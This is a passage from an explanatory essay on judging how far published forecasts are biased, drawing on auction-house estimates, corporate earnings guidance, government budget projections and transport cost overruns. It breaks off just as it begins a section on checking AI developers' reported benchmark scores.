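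But a slope of 0.969 is weak evidence of shading. If the logarithms of the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5, an honest house whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.26 would also produce a slope of about 0.97. Mei and Moses report that the errors on individual paintings tend to persist, which fresh random errors would not, but an honest expert could also misjudge the same painting twice.

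Ekelund and colleagues' result is harder to accept. Their intercept of 0.2287 and slope of 1.0426 imply that a painting estimated at $10,000 would fetch 86% more than its estimate, before adding the selection term. (The paper describes the intercept alone as a 20% underestimate, though 0.2287 corresponds to 26%.) The selection term has a negative coefficient, meaning that paintings which sold fetched less, relative to their estimates, than paintings in general would have. One would expect the opposite, since paintings go unsold when bids are too low. The equation that predicts which paintings sell is also weak, statistically significant only at the 10% level. McAndrew, Smith and Thompson's finding of no bias seems more believable, at least for French Impressionists, because it rests on a larger sample and a correction that works in the expected direction.

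The choice of average can determine whether estimates look too low or too high. Among the paintings in Aubry and colleagues' data that sold, the mean ratio of hammer price to estimate is 1.14, but the median is 0.88, because a few lots sold for many times their estimates. About 35% of the lots didn't sell, so more than two thirds of all lots offered failed to reach the midpoint of their estimates. A reader who bids on one painting probably cares about the median, while a dealer who buys hundreds may care more about the mean.

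### Predicting a house's errors

Aubry and colleagues tested whether a computer could predict which estimates would be wrong. They trained a neural network on nearly a million lots from 2008 to 2014. The network learned to predict the logarithm of the hammer price from a picture of each painting and details such as the artist, size, materials and auction house. They treated unsold lots as sales at 75% of the low estimate. To stop the network from memorising individual artists, they compressed each type of information into about ten numbers and hid a random fifth of the inputs during training.

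In a test on nearly 60,000 lots from 2015, the network explained 74% of the variation in prices, compared with 68% for an ordinary linear model and more than 90% for the auction houses' own estimates. The houses' experts could consider a painting's condition and ownership history, which the network could not.

The network's valuations still contained information that the estimates left out. More than 45% of lots failed to sell when the network's valuation was low relative to the house's estimate, compared with about 25% when it was high. At the low end, the average lot also fell short of its estimate by more than 0.2 in logarithms, or about 18%, while at the high end it exceeded the estimate. A less accurate source can therefore improve a more accurate one if it makes different mistakes.

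A second network learned to predict the ratio of price to estimate directly, and its predictions explained 6.7% of the variation in that ratio. This is strong evidence that the estimates contain predictable errors, but correcting them would reduce the typical error by only about 3%. Most of the gap between estimate and price for a single painting remains unpredictable.

The second network's predictions were also too extreme. When it predicted that two lots' log ratios would differ by 0.20, the actual difference averaged about 0.08. Even with nearly a million past lots, the researchers would have had to shrink its predictions by more than half. Errors that look systematic in old data may be partly due to chance, or may fade as the market changes.

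The errors persisted, however, for both artists and houses. Aubry and colleagues ranked artists by how their prices compared with estimates in 2008–2014. In 2015, prices for works by the lowest quarter fell about 21% short of estimates on average, while prices for works by the top quarter roughly matched them. Houses that gave relatively low estimates in the earlier years also tended to keep doing so.

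It is hard to tell whether this persistence is strategy or habit. A house can use high estimates to win business from sellers, or low ones to attract bidders and encourage sellers to accept lower reserves. Information about the house and the sale accounts for a good part of the network's success, which suggests that houses follow different policies. Removing this information from a version of the network that already lacked the estimate reduced the share of variation explained from 5.3% to 3.4%.

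The artist-level errors look more like habit, because they appear across all the houses. Estimates in 2015 were relatively low for artists whose works had recently risen in value and relatively high for those whose works had done badly, as if the experts were slow to update. This could also be strategic, since a house may not want to announce that an artist's market has fallen. The distinction matters mainly if a house's incentives change, such as when it starts guaranteeing sellers a minimum price, because a strategic bias might then change quickly and a habit probably would not.

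### When the estimate moves the price

All of these methods assume that the hammer price is independent of the estimate, so they understate the house's error if bidders rely on the estimate. Suppose a painting would fetch $100,000 with no published estimate, and the house estimates it at $130,000. If the estimate raises the price to $118,000, the record will show an overestimate of 10% instead of 30%. If it raises the price to $130,000, the record will show no error.

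Beggs and Graddy (2009) found evidence that old prices can also influence bidders in this way. Two similar paintings may have different price histories because one last sold in a boom and the other in a slump. The researchers compared each painting's previous price with a current price predicted from its characteristics, while allowing for any special quality that had shown up in the earlier sale. Among 94 Impressionist paintings that returned to auction, a previous price 10% above the current prediction went with a new price about 6% to 9% higher. The effect was weaker and less consistent for 47 contemporary works.

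The auction houses' estimates moved with paintings' earlier sale prices by about as much as the hammer prices did, so Beggs and Graddy found no bias when they compared estimates with hammer prices, even though outdated prices influenced both. A small measured error is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is honest or that it reflects what a painting is worth.

Mei and Moses looked for a similar effect from the estimates themselves. Auction houses began publishing estimates for all works in about 1973, so they took paintings that had sold three times and compared those whose second sale came before that date with those whose second sale came after. When the second sale came after 1973, the return between the first and second sales was about 4 percentage points higher, and the return between the second and third was about 4 points lower. Published estimates seemed to have raised the price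 at the second sale, and Mei and Moses concluded that some buyers were credulous.

Gershkov and Toxvaerd (2006), in *On Seller Estimates and Buyer Returns*, showed that honest estimates and fully rational bidders would produce the same pattern. By the linkage principle, prices rise when an auction house starts to publish reliable information. To show that buyers are too trusting, a researcher would have to find that prices rise by more than the information justifies.

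Estimates can also affect whether a painting sells. *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (2025) describes how sellers may fix on a high estimate and set a reserve that no bidder will meet. In *Failure to meet the reserve price*, Beggs and Graddy found that paintings that had failed to sell at auction earned significantly lower returns when they eventually sold. The failure may have put buyers off, or tastes may have already turned against the paintings.

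When a published number may have influenced the outcome it predicted, a later or more independent outcome provides a better check. Aubry and colleagues checked auction estimates this way, using 246 paintings that sold in 2015 and came back to auction by 2018. If high estimates had led buyers to overpay, paintings with high estimates relative to the network's valuation should have earned less on resale. They did, but the relationship was weak and significant only at the 10% level.

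## Adjusting for timing and form: the case of company earnings guidance

An auction house that set its estimates too high last year will probably do the same this year, so the average of its past errors is a reasonable correction. This works badly for companies' forecasts of their own earnings, because the same company may forecast too high at one time and too low at another. Suppose a company's forecasts are usually 8% too high a year ahead and 4% too low a month ahead, which averages to 2% too high. If a reader takes 2% off every forecast, the year-ahead forecasts will still be about 6% too high, and the month-ahead forecasts will go from 4% to about 6% too low.

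Guidance is a company's own forecast, usually of its earnings per share for the coming quarter or year. Analysts who follow the company also publish forecasts, and the consensus is the average or median of the analysts' forecasts. The earnings surprise is the difference between the company's reported earnings and the consensus. Executives may want a high consensus for most of the year, because it supports the share price, but a low one on the day of the results, because it is easier to beat.

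### Which earnings?

US companies have to report earnings under official accounting rules (GAAP), but most guidance refers to "street" earnings, which leave out unusual items such as the cost of closing a factory. In *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?*, Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013) looked up 100 forecasts by companies whose two earnings figures differed. Fifty-five clearly predicted street earnings, 6 clearly predicted GAAP earnings, and the rest gave both or were unclear.

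A reader who compares guidance with the wrong figure can get even the direction of the bias wrong. The same researchers examined 15,927 range forecasts for which the company's street and GAAP earnings later differed. Street earnings were below the range 14% of the time and above it 42% of the time, while GAAP earnings were below the range 58% of the time. Comparing this guidance with GAAP earnings would have made it look far too optimistic, when it was in fact too cautious more often than too optimistic.

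### From optimistic to beatable

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) tracked how analysts' forecasts changed as results approached, using US data from 1984 to 2001. The median forecast always started the year too high and then came down. In the 1980s it was still too high when the results arrived. From 1992 it fell below actual earnings two or three months before the results and ended about one cent per share too low. That error is small, but it can turn a miss into a beat, and share prices tend to fall more after a miss than they rise after a beat of the same size.

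The researchers suspected that executives were persuading analysts to lower their forecasts so that the company would beat them and the executives could then sell shares at a good price. Many companies let insiders trade only in a short period after results are announced. Before May 1991, US rules also made executives wait six months before selling shares they had bought with stock options. Once that rule changed, most could sell immediately.

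The researchers couldn't observe what executives told analysts, so they compared 35,287 company-quarters in which insiders were net sellers during the 20 trading days after results with 18,366 in which they weren't. Companies met or beat the final consensus in 66% of the selling quarters and 54% of the others. Insiders might simply sell after unexpected good news, so the researchers also looked only at quarters in which the first forecast was too high. By the time of the results, the consensus had fallen to or below actual earnings in 27% of the selling quarters and 21% of the others. Unexpected good news can't easily explain that difference, because earnings in these quarters were worse than analysts had first expected.

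The link with share sales held after adjustments for company size, growth and profitability, and it also appeared when companies were about to issue new shares. But the link is modest, and the evidence that executives caused it is indirect. A reader who expects insiders to sell should think it more likely that the late consensus is too low, but change her estimate only slightly.

### Forecasts that arrive with results

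In recent years companies have issued nearly 90% of their guidance with or just after the results for the period just ended. *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias* (Baginski, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) covers 29,559 such forecasts of annual earnings from 2001 to 2019. A company's new forecast turned out too high 70.6% of the time after it missed the consensus, and too low 57.7% of the time after it beat the consensus by more than two cents a share.

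A manager with bad results can use an optimistic forecast to suggest that the trouble is temporary. One with very good results may prefer a cautious forecast, to keep next year's targets from being too hard to reach. Managers could also make both errors honestly, by underestimating how long a surprise will last. Baginski and colleagues think at least some of the bias is deliberate, because it was larger when fewer analysts followed the company, when the risk of a lawsuit was lower and when managers had more reason to worry about their careers. These comparisons are suggestive, but inexperienced managers might both worry more about their careers and make more honest mistakes.

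The sign of a company's latest earnings surprise is more useful for correcting its earnings guidance than a theory of its motive. In 48% of cases, the company's result changed from one quarter to the next between missing the consensus, roughly meeting it and beating it easily, so the correction would have to change each time.

Managers also tend to issue more optimistic guidance when their company's average shareholder is holding its shares at a loss. In the fifth of companies whose shareholders had done worst since buying, guidance was too high by an average of 1.16% of the share price. In the fifth whose shareholders had done best, it was too low by 0.03%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a $40 share that earns $2 a year, 1.16% of the price is 46 cents, or 23% of earnings. A reader who took the 1.16% as a percentage of earnings would subtract only about 2 cents from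 the guidance.

### Reading a range

Companies gave a range in 38% of their quarterly forecasts for 1996 and 88% of those for 2010, according to Ciconte and colleagues. Many readers, including data providers and most researchers, use only the midpoint of the range. Suppose a company forecasts earnings of $2.00 to $2.20 a share. The table shows where actual earnings would have landed if this range had behaved like the 24,806 quarterly ranges that companies issued for 2002–2010.

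| Actual earnings | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Below $2.00 | 13.1% |
| $2.00 to just under $2.10 | 10.9% |
| Exactly $2.10 | 6.6% |
| Between $2.10 and $2.20 | 7.8% |
| Exactly $2.20 | 15.9% |
| Above $2.20 | 45.7% |

The median is $2.20 and the average is about $2.22, so a reader who wants a single number should start from the top of the range. Among fast-growing companies, which suffer more from a miss, the median was higher, at $2.24. The reader also shouldn't treat the range as a measure of uncertainty, because actual earnings landed outside it 59% of the time.

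This rule has not always held. For 1996–2001 the median was the midpoint, $2.10. For 2009 and 2010 it was about $2.28 and $2.30, perhaps because managers expected a worse economy than they got. A reader who uses ranges today should check where recent results have landed, because the pattern of 2002–2010 may no longer apply.

Some companies issued two or more ranges for the same quarter, so we can see how the bias changed while the quantity stayed the same. In 1996–2001, the first range came about 109 days before the results and the last about 44 days before. If the first range was $2.00 to $2.20, median earnings were $1.93, below the range, but if the last range was $2.00 to $2.20, they were $2.14. General pessimism among managers or accounting tricks can't easily explain this change, because the managers and the reported earnings were the same for both ranges. However, companies are probably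 more likely to issue a second range when the first has proved wrong, so these cases may overstate the change. In 2002–2010, median earnings were $2.20 for both the first and the last range, but average earnings were $2.11 for the first and $2.23 for the last.

### A consistent bias is easier to use

Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, compare two managers. The first always forecasts 3 cents too low. The second is 1 cent too low half the time and 1 cent too high the other half. Suppose investors expect earnings of 50 cents a share, and the first manager forecasts 48. They can add 3 cents and conclude that earnings will be 51, so a forecast below their expectations is good news. If the second manager forecasts 48, earnings could be 47 or 49.

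In the basic calculation, investors know the first manager's shading exactly and the forecast has no noise, so they give the corrected forecast a weight of 1. The second manager's noise has a variance of 1. If investors' own estimate of 50 has a standard deviation of 2 cents, they give the second manager's forecast a weight of 4/5, and their new estimate is 48.4. Although the second manager is more accurate, the first leaves investors with no uncertainty.

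Hilary and colleagues tested whether investors think this way, using 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002–2010, all by chief executives who had forecast at least six of the previous eight quarters. They called a chief executive consistent if the errors in past forecasts had varied less than those in the analysts' consensus, and accurate if most of those forecasts had been closer to actual earnings than the consensus. After the researchers removed the predictable part of the bias, share prices and analysts' forecasts responded more to guidance from consistent chief executives. The effect of consistency was roughly two to five times that of accuracy. Institutional investors and experienced analysts gave more weight to consistency, while small investors and inexperienced analysts gave more weight to accuracy.

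Six or eight quarters is a short record, so a reader should adjust a company's average error towards the average for similar companies, as with a small auction house. A new chief executive may also set guidance differently from the previous one.

### How far readers correct

Rogers and Stocken found that companies bias their forecasts both upward and downward, and that investors predict some of the bias and filter it out. They concluded that this filtering was not enough to deter managers from publishing self-serving forecasts. Later evidence also points to partial correction, though it differs between analysts and investors.

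Analysts seem to adjust company guidance very little. In Ciconte and colleagues' data for 2002–2010, a range of $2.00 to $2.20 would have led analysts to forecast about $2.11 on average, while actual earnings would have averaged $2.22. The analysts' adjustment covered only 9% of the gap between the midpoint of the range and actual earnings. But analysts rely on managers for information and may be happy to publish a number that the company can beat, so their forecasts may differ from what they believe.

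Investors did better. Share prices barely moved when the consensus before the guidance lay between the midpoint and the top of the range, although an investor who believed the midpoint would have seen bad news. News measured against the top of the range also explained slightly more of the variation in price changes than news measured against the midpoint (13.4% versus 12.3%). This second result is weaker than it looks, because the top also fitted best in 1996–2001, when actual earnings were typically near the middle, so investors may have been reading ranges optimistically all along.

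Investors were slower to adjust for bias in annual guidance issued alongside results. Baginski and colleagues found that share prices did not allow for the bias at first, but did over the next 60 days. The correction came sooner if the manager had a history of biased forecasts or the company had more sophisticated shareholders. The optimistic guidance that companies give to disappointed shareholders also seems to lift share prices temporarily. Prices rose about 1.2 percentage points more on that guidance than on guidance from companies with contented shareholders, and did about 1 point worse when the actual earnings came out.

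The analyst consensus is therefore a poor check on guidance. Baginski and colleagues report that the bias in analysts' forecasts was more than 90% smaller when managers issued no forecast with their results. A reader who averages guidance with a consensus that analysts updated after the guidance came out is largely counting the guidance twice. The consensus from the day before the guidance is more independent, although managers may have influenced that too.

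*When Do Analysts Adjust for Biases in Management Guidance?* (Tan, Libby and Hunton, 2010) seems to answer the question directly, but it is unusable. It looked at the effects of a company's track record and of analysts' own incentives. The journal retracted it in 2015, after Bentley University found that Hunton, who had supplied the data, had fabricated data in his research. His co-authors, who had not known, asked for the retraction. An earlier paper by the same three, *Does the Form of Management Earnings Guidance Affect Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (2006), compared single figures with ranges and is also retracted. Older papers, including that of Ciconte and colleagues, cite the 2006 experiments without a warning, so a person or a language model could easily pick up the findings second-hand.

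### Noise or suspicion

Share prices respond less to guidance above the consensus than to guidance below it. *Walk Ups versus Walk Downs* (Cohen, Marcus and colleagues, 2013) proposes that good news is noisier, an alternative to the obvious explanation that investors distrust good news from people who profit by spreading it. In 19,676 company-quarters from 2001–2011, upward and downward guidance had almost the same average bias, but the mean squared error of upward guidance was about three times as large, which alone would justify giving it less weight.

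Their test uses share prices on the day of the results. If investors had fully believed the guidance, prices would respond only to the difference between actual earnings and the guidance. If they had partly discounted it, prices would also rise when earnings matched upward guidance. From the size of this extra response, the researchers inferred that investors had given upward guidance a weight of about 0.65 (a discount of about a third) and downward guidance a weight of 0.89.

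Those figures compare companies with one another. Investors know roughly what a company usually earns, so it makes more sense to compare each company with its own average. After adjusting for that average and for the year, investors gave upward guidance a weight of 0.88 and downward guidance a weight of 0.96. In the same kind of comparison, the guidance was accurate enough to justify weights of 0.88 and 0.98, so investors seem to have discounted it by about the right amount.

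But a discount of 12% is too small to explain the whole difference in how prices respond. With the same adjustments, guidance that was above the consensus by 1% of the share price raised the price by an extra 2.7%, while guidance that was below by the same amount lowered it by an extra 4.6%. The response to good news was therefore about 41% weaker, whereas weights of 0.88 and 0.96 would make it only about 9% weaker. Suspicion could account for some of the rest, as could the results that companies often publish at the same time, which also move prices.

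The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because uncertainty about shading and ordinary noise reduce the weight in the same way. A reader can apply the discount without separating them. If a company usually earns $2.00 and forecasts $2.20, discounting the $0.20 difference by 12% gives an estimate of about $2.18. Subtracting more just because the news is good would be a mistake on this evidence, since upward guidance was no more biased on average.

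### A checklist for guidance

Once she knows which definition of earnings the company is using, a reader can ask:

- How far away are the results? She should compare the guidance with past forecasts made equally far ahead.
- Is it a single figure or a range? For a range, she should find out where recent results landed between the bottom and the top, and start from there.
- What news came with it? After a miss she should lean towards a lower figure, and after a large beat towards a higher one.
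- Are insiders or the company likely to sell shares after the results? If so, late forecasts are more likely to be too low.
- How much have past errors varied? If they have varied a lot, she should correct for the average error and also give the guidance less weight.

She should not add up a separate correction for each answer, because the corrections can overlap. Late forecasts, for example, are often ranges from companies whose insiders are about to sell, so the usual error for late ranges already includes some of the effect of the sales. With enough data, she can estimate the effects together in one regression. Otherwise she should use the average error of the past forecasts most like this one, and adjust it only for anything unusual about this case.

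## Correcting official projections with the record of similar cases

When a forecaster has little or no track record, a reader can correct its projection using a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. A company reports its earnings every three months, so a reader soon has a record of how far its guidance misses. A city planning its first tram line has no such record, and the line may open ten years after the council votes for it, so the reference class could be tram lines in other cities. A finance ministry makes only about three non-overlapping three-year budget forecasts in a decade, so the reference class could be past forecasts from many countries.

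### Budget and growth forecasts

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average the forecasts were too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth too optimistic by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
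| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Errors in the growth forecasts explain much of the budget error. When growth fell one point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell about half a point short, so the growth bias accounts for roughly 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error in three-year forecasts.

The three-year bias was larger in booms, rising by about 0.3% of GDP for each 1% by which output was above its trend when the ministry made its forecast. Suppose a ministry forecasts a deficit of 1% of GDP in three years' time. The corrected forecast is a deficit of about 2.4% if output is on trend, and about 3.2% if output is 3% above trend. Both figures are rough, because the typical error after this correction is still about 3% of GDP.

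The averages may also be too high for ordinary times. Many of the three-year records for European countries cover only 2001–2009, so they end in the financial crisis, when even an unbiased forecaster would have looked optimistic.

The evidence for shading is better among members of the euro, whose rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. The optimism of their forecasts increased more in booms than that of other countries' forecasts. Most of them kept forecasting deficits below 3% even while exceeding that limit, according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*. Frankel found optimistic growth forecasts but no optimism about the budget in the five years before they joined, when admission depended on the actual deficit. This suggests that governments shade a budget forecast when the forecast itself can satisfy the rule. Some of the bias could be more innocent, since a ministry may publish an ambitious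 target to restrain spending and then miss it.

A few governments forecast cautiously. Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Chile, which has protected its forecasters from political pressure since 2000, showed no optimism in its budget forecasts and underestimated growth by 0.8 points when forecasting a year ahead. Applying the 33-country average to any of these countries would make the forecast worse. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to avoid missing a balanced-budget target. A deficit target seems to have produced caution in Canada but optimism in the euro area, so a reader can't tell which way to correct a forecast just from knowing that a target exists.

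### The White House and the Congressional Budget Office

The United States has official forecasts from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress. Frankel cites a 2000 study that found OMB less accurate than CBO on growth, inflation and unemployment. But OMB overestimated revenue in 1986–1993 and underestimated it in 1993–1999, so its errors haven't always gone in the same direction.

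Independent forecasters also make ordinary errors. In 2001 the White House projected ten-year budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion, and the outlook soon swung to a deficit of about the same size. CBO, which is independent of the White House, had projected an even larger surplus that January.

CBO's June 2024 projection of the deficit for fiscal 2025 was too high by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, according to CBO (2026). It underestimated revenue by 6% and spending by 2%. More than half of the error in the deficit came from customs duties, which rose with the new tariffs of 2025. Without them, the projection was too high by 0.3% of GDP. The January 2025 projection came within $13 billion of a deficit of almost $2 trillion. CBO's projections made as far ahead as the June 2024 one have missed by an average of 1.1% of GDP in either direction, so a miss of 0.7% is no reason to think the office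 habitually overstates deficits. For a CBO deficit projection made a few months ahead, a sensible correction for shading is close to zero.

OMB projects growth of about 3% a year over the next few years, while CBO projects about 1.8% a year after 2026, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* shows that the professional forecasters' median is also well below the administration's path in the later years. The 1.2-point gap between OMB and CBO is close to the average bias that Frankel found two years ahead. Some of the gap may come from different policy assumptions rather than shading, since the White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies and CBO assumes that current law will continue. CBO (2025) compares its own economic forecasts with those of the administration and private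 forecasters as far back as 1976, which gives readers a starting point for seeing how such disagreements have usually ended.

### Why public projects run over budget

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) provides the best-known reference class for construction costs. It compares the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with their budgets at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of cases.

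| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". They reasoned by elimination. If the cause were poor methods or bad luck, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and the errors should have shrunk as methods improved, but they found that accuracy had not improved over 70 years. If planners were simply optimistic, they should have learned from experience. The remaining explanation was the planners' incentives, since a low estimate helps a project win approval and nobody is penalized much when it proves wrong.

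Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had some direct evidence of lying. The planning scholar Martin Wachs had interviewed American transit planners, several of whom admitted to "cooking" forecasts. One had repeatedly lowered the projected costs and raised the projected passenger numbers to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. But Wachs studied only a few projects and called most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

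Someone who plans four railways in a career, and sees the final cost of the first one 12 years later, has little chance to learn, which weakens the argument from learning. In their later work, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors treat overconfidence as a root cause alongside misrepresentation.

### Overruns without deception

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, disputed the first step, that honest errors would cancel out. Suppose a council is choosing between two bridge designs, each of which would actually cost 100 million. Engineers honestly estimate the cost of each design, and each estimate is equally likely to be 80 million or 120 million. The council picks the design with the lower estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 80 million, and the bridge runs 25% over budget. Otherwise, both estimates are 120 million, and it comes in 17% under.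 The average overrun is about 15%, even though all the estimates were honest.

This is selection bias, and it affects projections of demand as well as cost, because the chosen projects also tend to be those with overestimated benefits. To see how large it could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that competed for places in Sweden's investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, simulated forecasts by adding random errors, and chose the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects ran about 15% over budget and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. At 50%, both figures were around 30%. The bias also grew with competition. With a standard deviation of 40% and only one proposal in ten chosen, costs were almost 40% higher than forecast.

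Real cost overruns average between 0% and 50% in the 21 studies that Eliasson and Fosgerau cite, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. Whether it does depends on how large the honest errors are, which nobody can observe directly. They say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

Comparing types of project doesn't settle the question either. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that roads may have smaller overruns because American states get most of their highway money by formula, so planners have less to gain from a low estimate. But projects that don't compete for money are also less affected by selection. The interviews remain the best evidence of deception, and they show that it happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes.

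A reader who sees proposals before anyone has chosen among them should expect every estimate to be too low if overruns come from deception. But if overruns come from selection, the estimates may be right on average, and adjusting every proposal for the overruns of finished projects would make the typical one look too expensive.

### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, challenged the data as well as the explanation. They argued that the 258 projects were not a representative sample, and that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overruns because the design isn't settled by then. They preferred to measure from the budget when contracts are signed.

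Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract budget is the right one for judging builders, but a politician deciding whether to build needs to know how wrong the estimate in front of her is likely to be. That seems right. They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative but argued that it understates the problem, because managers of badly run projects are less willing to release their data. They also noted that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in Love's own sample had cost overruns.

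Their defence of the sample is less convincing where they say that any sample size will do once a result is statistically significant, because a significant result from a skewed sample is still skewed. They report that later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed the original findings, but confidentiality agreements often prevent them from publishing the data, so outsiders can't easily check. The critics were not persuaded. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays, came from flaws in the method.

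The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) follows Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimates rose by an average of 28% for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, while costs rose by only about 7% from the final go-ahead to completion. Eliasson works at the Swedish Transport Administration, which draws up the plans, so he isn't a disinterested judge of its estimates, but he doesn't use the 7% to excuse the agency. Sweden almost never cancels a project once it is in the plan, so he argues that the real decision comes years before the formal one, when the estimate is least reliable.

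### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting uses a record like this to correct the estimate for a new project. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* defines it as predicting the outcome of a planned action from the actual outcomes of similar ones. According to Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the first project planners applied it to was Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. Suppose a city has budgeted 100 million for a tram line.

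1. **Choose the class.** The reader finds ten finished tram lines with budgets from the same stage of planning.
2. **Plot the overruns.** She puts them in order: −5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 130%. On a graph, she would plot each overrun against the share of projects that stayed at or below it.
3. **Pick an acceptable chance of exceeding the budget.** The city would struggle to borrow more, so it accepts a chance of 20%.
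4. **Read off the uplift.** Two of the ten lines ran over by more than 55%, so the uplift (the percentage to add) is 55%, and the budget becomes 155 million.

If the city accepted an even chance of exceeding its budget, the uplift would be about 35%, halfway between the overruns on the fifth and sixth lines. The average overrun is higher, at 40%, because one very expensive project raises it. A ministry paying for a hundred such lines should therefore budget 140 million for each.

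Ten projects are too few for a reliable 20% figure, which here depends on one or two lines. Governments can use larger classes. The Department for Transport published its first uplifts of this kind in 2004, and for an estimate of 100 million they give the following budgets, in millions:

| Accepted chance of exceeding the budget | Road | Rail | Bridge or tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 115 | 140 | 123 |
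| 40% | 124 | 145 | 126 |
| 30% | 127 | 151 | 134 |
| 20% | 132 | 157 | 155 |
| 10% | 145 | 168 | 183 |

If planners accept a 50% chance of a cost overrun, a railway needs a larger uplift than a bridge or tunnel. If they accept only a 10% chance, the bridge or tunnel needs the larger uplift, because the costs of bridges and tunnels vary more. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus suggested allowing 10% for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast, so even an uplift of 83% would have been too small, but investors could have seen from it that 10% was much too low.

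These 2004 figures illustrate the method, but a real project needs the current ones. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects has since produced new curves, which are in the Department for Transport's *TAG* optimism bias workbook.

In the terms of the auction example, the method assumes a slope of 1 and takes the average error from other people's projects. It deliberately ignores anything unusual about the project itself, because planners always have reasons why theirs will go better than the last one. It also can't improve a choice between similar projects. If every rail proposal gets the same uplift, the one that looked cheapest still looks cheapest. Requiring a higher ratio of benefits to costs doesn't remove the bias either, because, as Eliasson and Fosgerau show, stricter selection makes the average disappointment larger.

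### How the correction goes wrong

A promoter can choose a reference class that suits the project. In the 2002 data, road costs exceeded estimates by 22% in Europe and 8% in North America. An American highway department with an estimate of 100 million could therefore argue for a budget of 108 million instead of the 120 million implied by the average for all roads. But the difference between the continents could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The reader should choose the class before she sees the overruns. If somebody proposes a narrower class, she can adjust its average towards the broader class's average, as with a small auction house.

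She may also add an uplift to a number that already contains one. The Department for Transport applies its uplifts to a base cost that excludes any allowance for risk or optimism. If the 100 million for a railway consists of a base cost of 80 million and a contingency of 20 million, applying the 57% uplift to the base cost gives about 126 million, while applying it to the full 100 million gives 157 million. Other reference classes may use budgets that include contingencies, in which case the full 100 million is the right starting point. The right uplift also depends on the stage of planning. A Swedish project that has just received its final go-ahead needs an uplift of about 7% on average, and an uplift meant for early plans would be several times too large.

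An average uplift can also fit individual projects poorly. Most of the Swedish projects changed little in cost during planning, but a minority became far more expensive, so the average would be too high for most of them and much too low for the rest. A reader may learn more by finding out, where possible, whether anyone has surveyed the ground or whether the landowners have agreed to sell than by getting a better estimate of the average.

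Old errors may no longer be a good guide if forecasting methods have changed. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns fell sharply after Norway introduced outside reviews of its early cost estimates, and also fell after Britain adopted reference class forecasting. An uplift based on projects from before such a reform will be too large for later ones. Uplifts can also increase overruns by changing how people behave. Eliasson mentions a study of Italian projects in which public authorities set budgets too high and large overruns still occurred during construction, possibly because the generous contingencies gave contractors room to ask for more. Promoters who know that a ministry will add 40% can lower their own estimates to compensate. A ministry that uses uplifts therefore has to keep comparing new base estimates with final costs, and update the uplifts as projects finish.

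## Reading AI developers' claims about what their models can do

When an AI developer announces a test score, anyone with access to the model can rerun the test within days, so a track record builds up quickly. A ministry, by comparison, may wait ten years to learn what a railway cost. But even an accurate score can mislead readers about the model.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is the best at programming because it solved 90% of the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule). The claim could be inflated in four ways:

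- The developer misreported the score, and the model really solved fewer tasks.
- The model solved 90% only in a setup that suited it, for instance with special tools.
- The developer tried twenty benchmarks and announced the ones on which the model did best.
- The model is good at the benchmark but much less useful to a working programmer.

Rerunning a developer's test can expose a false score, but it can't show which other tests the developer left out or whether the model helps anyone at work. Readers need different evidence to check each of these.

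### Reported and independent scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked for misreported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. For each developer, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score with its own result.

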